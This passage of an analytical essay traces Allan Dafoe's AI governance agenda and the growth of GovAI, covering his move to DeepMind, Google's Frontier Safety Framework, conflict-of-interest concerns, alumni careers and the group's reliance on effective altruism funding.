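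Dafoe's better argument for readers worried about the present was that many near-term security problems, such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled hacking, are "lite" versions of later ones, so solving them now could help people prepare for the larger versions. This gives researchers a good reason to work on surveillance or job losses today, but less reason to work on something like a biased hiring program, unless they expect the problem to grow.

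Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the dispute conflated several questions. Researchers may differ over whether to study current or advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest. They wrote that Dafoe's group focused mostly on the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems. An injustice caused by today's software could also last for generations, which is easy to overlook in a debate between two camps.

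There is some evidence on whether attention to extreme risks reduces attention to present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding and institutional priorities. That question is more relevant to a research agenda, because a researcher who spends a year on great-power war cannot spend the same year on hiring software.

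### The agenda and later events

In 2018 researchers did most basic AI work in the open, and Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as dangerous or strategically valuable. The work did become less open, though companies drove the change more than governments did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The technology has still spread despite this secrecy. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese and only some months behind the leading models.

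Dafoe also asked what legal tools a state might use to control AI companies. The Pentagon used one in its later dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. It was using its power as a customer, which is much less than taking over research, but the dispute concerned two of the technologies that Dafoe had linked to totalitarianism.

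His view of relations between China and the West has held up less well. He was comparing them with other arms races, which is an easy standard to meet, and the agenda itself mentions the American trade war with China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and by December 2026 senators were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chip smuggling. Trust was one of only two conditions for a deal on which AI had looked promising, so the case for expecting a deal now depends more on a shared fear of catastrophe.

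International standards have developed slowly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments, including to publish how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has gone further and called for international oversight of AI. Dafoe had written that cooperation often begins with norms and later develops into treaties and institutions, and the Seoul commitments fit that first stage. But they did not create even the standards agency he had considered feasible in 2018.

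## The Oxford group and its influence on the field

Dafoe's research group began at Yale and changed its name several times as it moved to Oxford. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, dates the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale to 2016, the Governance of AI Program at Oxford to 2017, and the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to 2018. When Dafoe spoke in Boston in 2017, the host introduced him as a Yale professor who was helping FHI build an "AI Politics and Policy Group", probably an early name for the Oxford programme. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI presented "Center" as a new name meant to signal growth, though Wiblin and Harris had already used it in May 2018.

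GovAI calls Dafoe its founder and credits Jade Leung with helping to co-found and lead it. In 2018 Leung was a recent hire who shared project management with Markus Anderljung, so GovAI is presumably crediting her with building up the Center, not with starting the original Yale group.

Carrick Flynn also took part in the early work and wrote a paper with Bostrom and Dafoe on policy for superintelligent AI. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe suggested that newcomers might start by emailing Flynn. Flynn thought the field most needed "disentangling research", or working out what the questions are before trying to answer them. Dafoe agreed, but he found that kind of work hard to do at scale and thought there were already enough clear questions for ordinary researchers to start on. Flynn helped to shape the group and recruit for it, whether or not he counts as a founder.

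Dafoe told Wiblin that "almost a dozen" people were working on AI governance at FHI. In the annual report he counted five full-time researchers, so the larger number presumably included affiliates and part-time staff. He also reported more than ten research outputs for the year, including Bostrom's paper on whether some future invention might devastate civilisation by default and the survey of AI researchers, which had first appeared in 2017. The list seems to cover the work of a wider network over more than one year.

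Dafoe's group had modest funding of its own. It had received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang on another grant, worth $250,000, from a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, had just awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole, roughly thirty times the two smaller grants combined. Some of that award presumably supported Dafoe's group too.

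### Two reports from 2018

The group first reached a wide audience with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by Miles Brundage with authors from several institutions. GovAI described it as "incubated and largely prepared" at Oxford. Brundage and his colleagues surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack computer systems, cause physical harm or manipulate politics. They expected AI to make many existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For example, a fraudster who studies each victim before writing to them can deceive only so many people in a day, but a program that did the research and writing could send equally convincing messages to many more.

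GovAI counted coverage of the report in more than 50 outlets, including the BBC, *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. That is a lot for a report by academics, but press coverage is weak evidence that anyone changed a policy.

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* had a narrower subject, China's AI strategy. The Chinese government had made AI a top priority, and Ding compared its strategy with earlier Chinese plans for science and technology. He then built an index of a country's potential in AI from drivers of progress such as hardware, data and talented scientists. China scored well behind the United States overall, with access to data as its main advantage.

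Ding's figures bear on Dafoe's fear that talk of an arms race could help start one. If American officials believe that China is about to overtake them, they have a reason to hurry, and the figures weakened that reason. Dozens of outlets cited Ding's report, including *The Washington Post* and Bloomberg. Ding also started a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, and he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner to warn against treating AI as a contest that only one country can win.

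### A forecast about the field

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe predicted that AI strategy would probably have "a really much more substantial research community" in two years. He based this on what had happened in AI safety. The subject was still close to taboo at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where, according to one story, a doctoral student and his supervisor met, neither having known that the other was interested in it. By a second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, leading labs had people working on safety. Dafoe thought AI strategy was about two years behind because social scientists were further from the technology and slower to notice the problem.

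The forecast was right. In January 2019, for example, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, far more than Dafoe's group had ever had. But the forecast was also fairly safe, since a few dozen new hires would greatly expand a field of a few dozen people. Dafoe was recruiting for the field himself, and a single funder could make the forecast come true.

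### The move to DeepMind

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre without his appointment there. The group decided to become an independent nonprofit. It had already considered doing so, partly because it would have less administration and partly because most of its members worked at other institutions.

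GovAI relaunched on 28 October 2021. Ben Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president, and the organisation raised $3.8 million for the following years, according to its annual report. The timing proved fortunate, because Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

Dafoe explained his decision to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He had been informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder. He believed he could give better advice from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could speak to more of the people making them. He also argued that outcomes at critical moments in history depend greatly on the ideas and character of the people present. He wanted to strengthen leaders who took safety seriously, and he thought Hassabis and Legg did.

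This is in slight tension with his earlier work. In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe had argued that competition overrides most people's choices in the long run, and even a well-intentioned chief executive has rivals. In the interview, he answered that people should look for places where their effort has a lasting effect, rather than places where the system will cancel it out. A crisis may be such a place. Japan's leaders could not have kept the steamships away forever, but they had some choice about how to respond when they came. It is much less obvious whether a company racing to build advanced AI offers the same kind of opportunity.

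At DeepMind, Dafoe first led a team on long-term strategy and governance. When recruiting, DeepMind described the team's task as mapping the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommending better ways to govern it. Dafoe says in *Select Recorded Talks* that by July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance and oversaw tests for dangerous capabilities. "Frontier" here means the most advanced general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini.

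The best-known product of this work is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on extreme risks. Google identifies abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, sets a level at which each would become dangerous, and then tests how close its models are to those levels. If a model approaches one, the company has to decide on protections, which may include tighter security against theft or limits on what users can do with the model.

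The framework is some evidence that Dafoe achieved what he went to DeepMind to do. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, a year before Google's, so Google might well have written one without him. The framework is also voluntary, and Google can change it.

### The risk of working for a company

When GovAI announced its plans in 2021, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a DeepMind employee would co-lead an organisation that studied regulation. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and strict rules on AI could lower Alphabet's share price. The commenter later retracted a claim that Alphabet is obliged to maximise that price but stood by the rest of the objection.

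GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, such as ranking how responsibly AI labs behave. It planned a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia. It also said that its work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". GovAI may have meant this to reassure, but a critic could equally see it as a sign of the problem.

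The safeguards are sensible, and GovAI later published a conflict-of-interest policy and said it did not accept money from private companies. But the safeguards apply to decisions that someone has already raised. Many people in this field have moved between GovAI and the labs, and the safeguards do little about a researcher who never proposes an awkward project because a future employer might dislike it.

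Dafoe was still a trustee of GovAI in July 2024, but its 2026 staff list, *Team*, includes him only as an affiliate. The four directors are Ding, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. None works for a leading AI company, and the two academics make up half the board, which is within the limit GovAI proposed.

A change of leadership at Google DeepMind has also tested Dafoe's bet on particular leaders. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Hassabis's new role as closer to the scientific side of AI. When a chief executive is replaced, an adviser whose influence came from their relationship has to build a new one with the successor.

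Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the organisation that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

This was probably not Dafoe's team. In 2025 he described his own as "quite small" and named the responsibility teams among its partners, and GovAI still places him at Google DeepMind, now as senior director of frontier strategy and governance. He may nevertheless be close to the same part of the company. Stanford's profile *Tom Lue* lists legal, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance" teams under Lue, DeepMind's vice-president for frontier AI global affairs. If Dafoe's team is one of these, the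 people who assess the risks of Google's models and those who argue the company's case to governments share a manager. That could give safety researchers more say over policy or make inconvenient findings harder to raise.

### Where the people went

Dafoe has said that GovAI did well while he was there and better after he left. It had five full-time researchers in 2018. By 2026 it listed about 60 people, including 26 in research posts. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in 2025. Much of its work is now training. It hosts visiting scholars, has managers who support them, and offers a fellowship in Washington.

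Several people from the early years now hold influential positions:

| Person | Early work with the group | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Studied the balance of attack and defence with Dafoe | Executive director of GovAI |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager | Principal researcher at GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Project manager, later a leader of the group | Chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister |
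| Robert Trager | Modelled the costs of anarchy with Dafoe | International governance lead at GovAI |
| Jeffrey Ding | Wrote the report on China | Assistant professor at George Washington University |
| Baobao Zhang | Surveyed AI researchers | Associate professor at Syracuse University |
| Helen Toner | Co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article | Interim executive director of CSET |

Leung's career is the group's clearest link to a government. She went from Oxford to OpenAI and then to the British institute that tests advanced models. This complicates the worry about company jobs, since she took what she had learned at OpenAI into public service.

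Among other affiliates, Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, and Stephen Clare is the lead writer for the next *International AI Safety Report*. Four affiliates, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind.

A list like this is the usual evidence for Dafoe's influence, but it can't separate what GovAI taught people from how well it chose them. GovAI chose able people who already wanted to work on AI and who would probably have done well without it. The best test would compare them with similar applicants whom the group narrowly turned away. There must have been many such applicants, because Dafoe reported in 2018 that the group had more interest than it could handle.

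In 2020 Dafoe and several co-authors, including researchers at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which argued for building AI that helps people and machines cooperate. The paper takes up the commitment problems he had studied between states. According to GovAI, it led to a $15 million foundation for the subject. Dafoe became a co-founder and trustee of the foundation.

His 2018 agenda had a more diffuse effect. Members of the group went on to work on many of its questions. For example, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe returned to the Baruch Plan in 2021. They found that radical proposals for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Zwetsloot wrote a syllabus on AI and international security for readers from either field. This work is good evidence that the group used the agenda to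 plan its research, but weaker evidence that outsiders did.

### Dafoe's part beside others'

Much of the early interest in AI governance came from Bostrom. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that *Superintelligence* had a "huge impact" on awareness of the dangers, and he thought AI strategy followed directly from concern about transformative AI. Dafoe's group grew within Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom did around 50 media interviews and appearances in 2018.

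Dafoe turned a philosopher's warning into research that social scientists could do. Dafoe, who had worked in a political science department, advised students to present AI to their professors as a case of something familiar, such as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A supervisor who would reject a thesis on superintelligence might accept one on how states had controlled such technologies in the past.

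Other people were governing AI, or studying how to govern it, independently of the Oxford group. Scholars of AI ethics such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were documenting bias in facial analysis software that companies were already selling. China had its national strategy before Ding described it, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. That year, GovAI described most of its work so far as "fairly foundational" and said its concrete advice to policymakers had increased only in the previous year or two, so its direct effect on the first wave of AI policy must have been small.

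Dafoe's claim to influence is strongest in the part of the field that deals with advanced AI and extreme risks. He recruited early, gave researchers a shared set of questions and built an organisation that continued after he stopped leading it and after the institute that had housed it closed.

### A narrow base

That part of the field also drew on the small effective altruism (EA) community. GovAI researchers gave six talks at EA Global conferences in 2018. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, encouraged its audience to take up this work. After GovAI left Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing its money. GovAI's advisory board in 2021 included Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

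GovAI's funding was just as concentrated. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About four-fifths of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which had also paid for much of FHI and for the launch of CSET. Two organisations that might have checked GovAI's assumptions therefore depended on the same funder.

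A funder can influence a field without interfering in its research. People who share the funder's priorities apply for its grants, while people who think biased hiring software is the more pressing problem look elsewhere or leave the subject. After some years, the field may appear to agree about extreme risks partly because of who could afford to stay. Gebru's objection to effective altruism's influence on AI research therefore has some merit, even for readers who accept that the risks are real.

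The best reply is that few others were willing to fund this work. Dafoe said in 2017 that when he presented it to political scientists, none of the doctoral students thought it was crazy, and one joked about no longer having to quit smoking. But their discipline gave little support to research on the future, and someone at Yale asked how he would study it empirically. Waiting for universities to support the work might have delayed the field by several years.

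GovAI also worked with people well outside the movement. Its 2021 seminars included the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz on inequality and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, on digital democracy. These were real efforts to broaden the discussion, though inviting outside speakers is easier than finding new people to hire or new sources of money.

In GovAI's 2021 report, Garfinkel praised his colleagues for what they had given up to enter the field. Many had retrained, moved across the world or turned down better-paid work. He rightly presented this as evidence of their sincerity. But people rarely make such sacrifices for a cause they doubt, so requiring them also tends to keep sceptics out.
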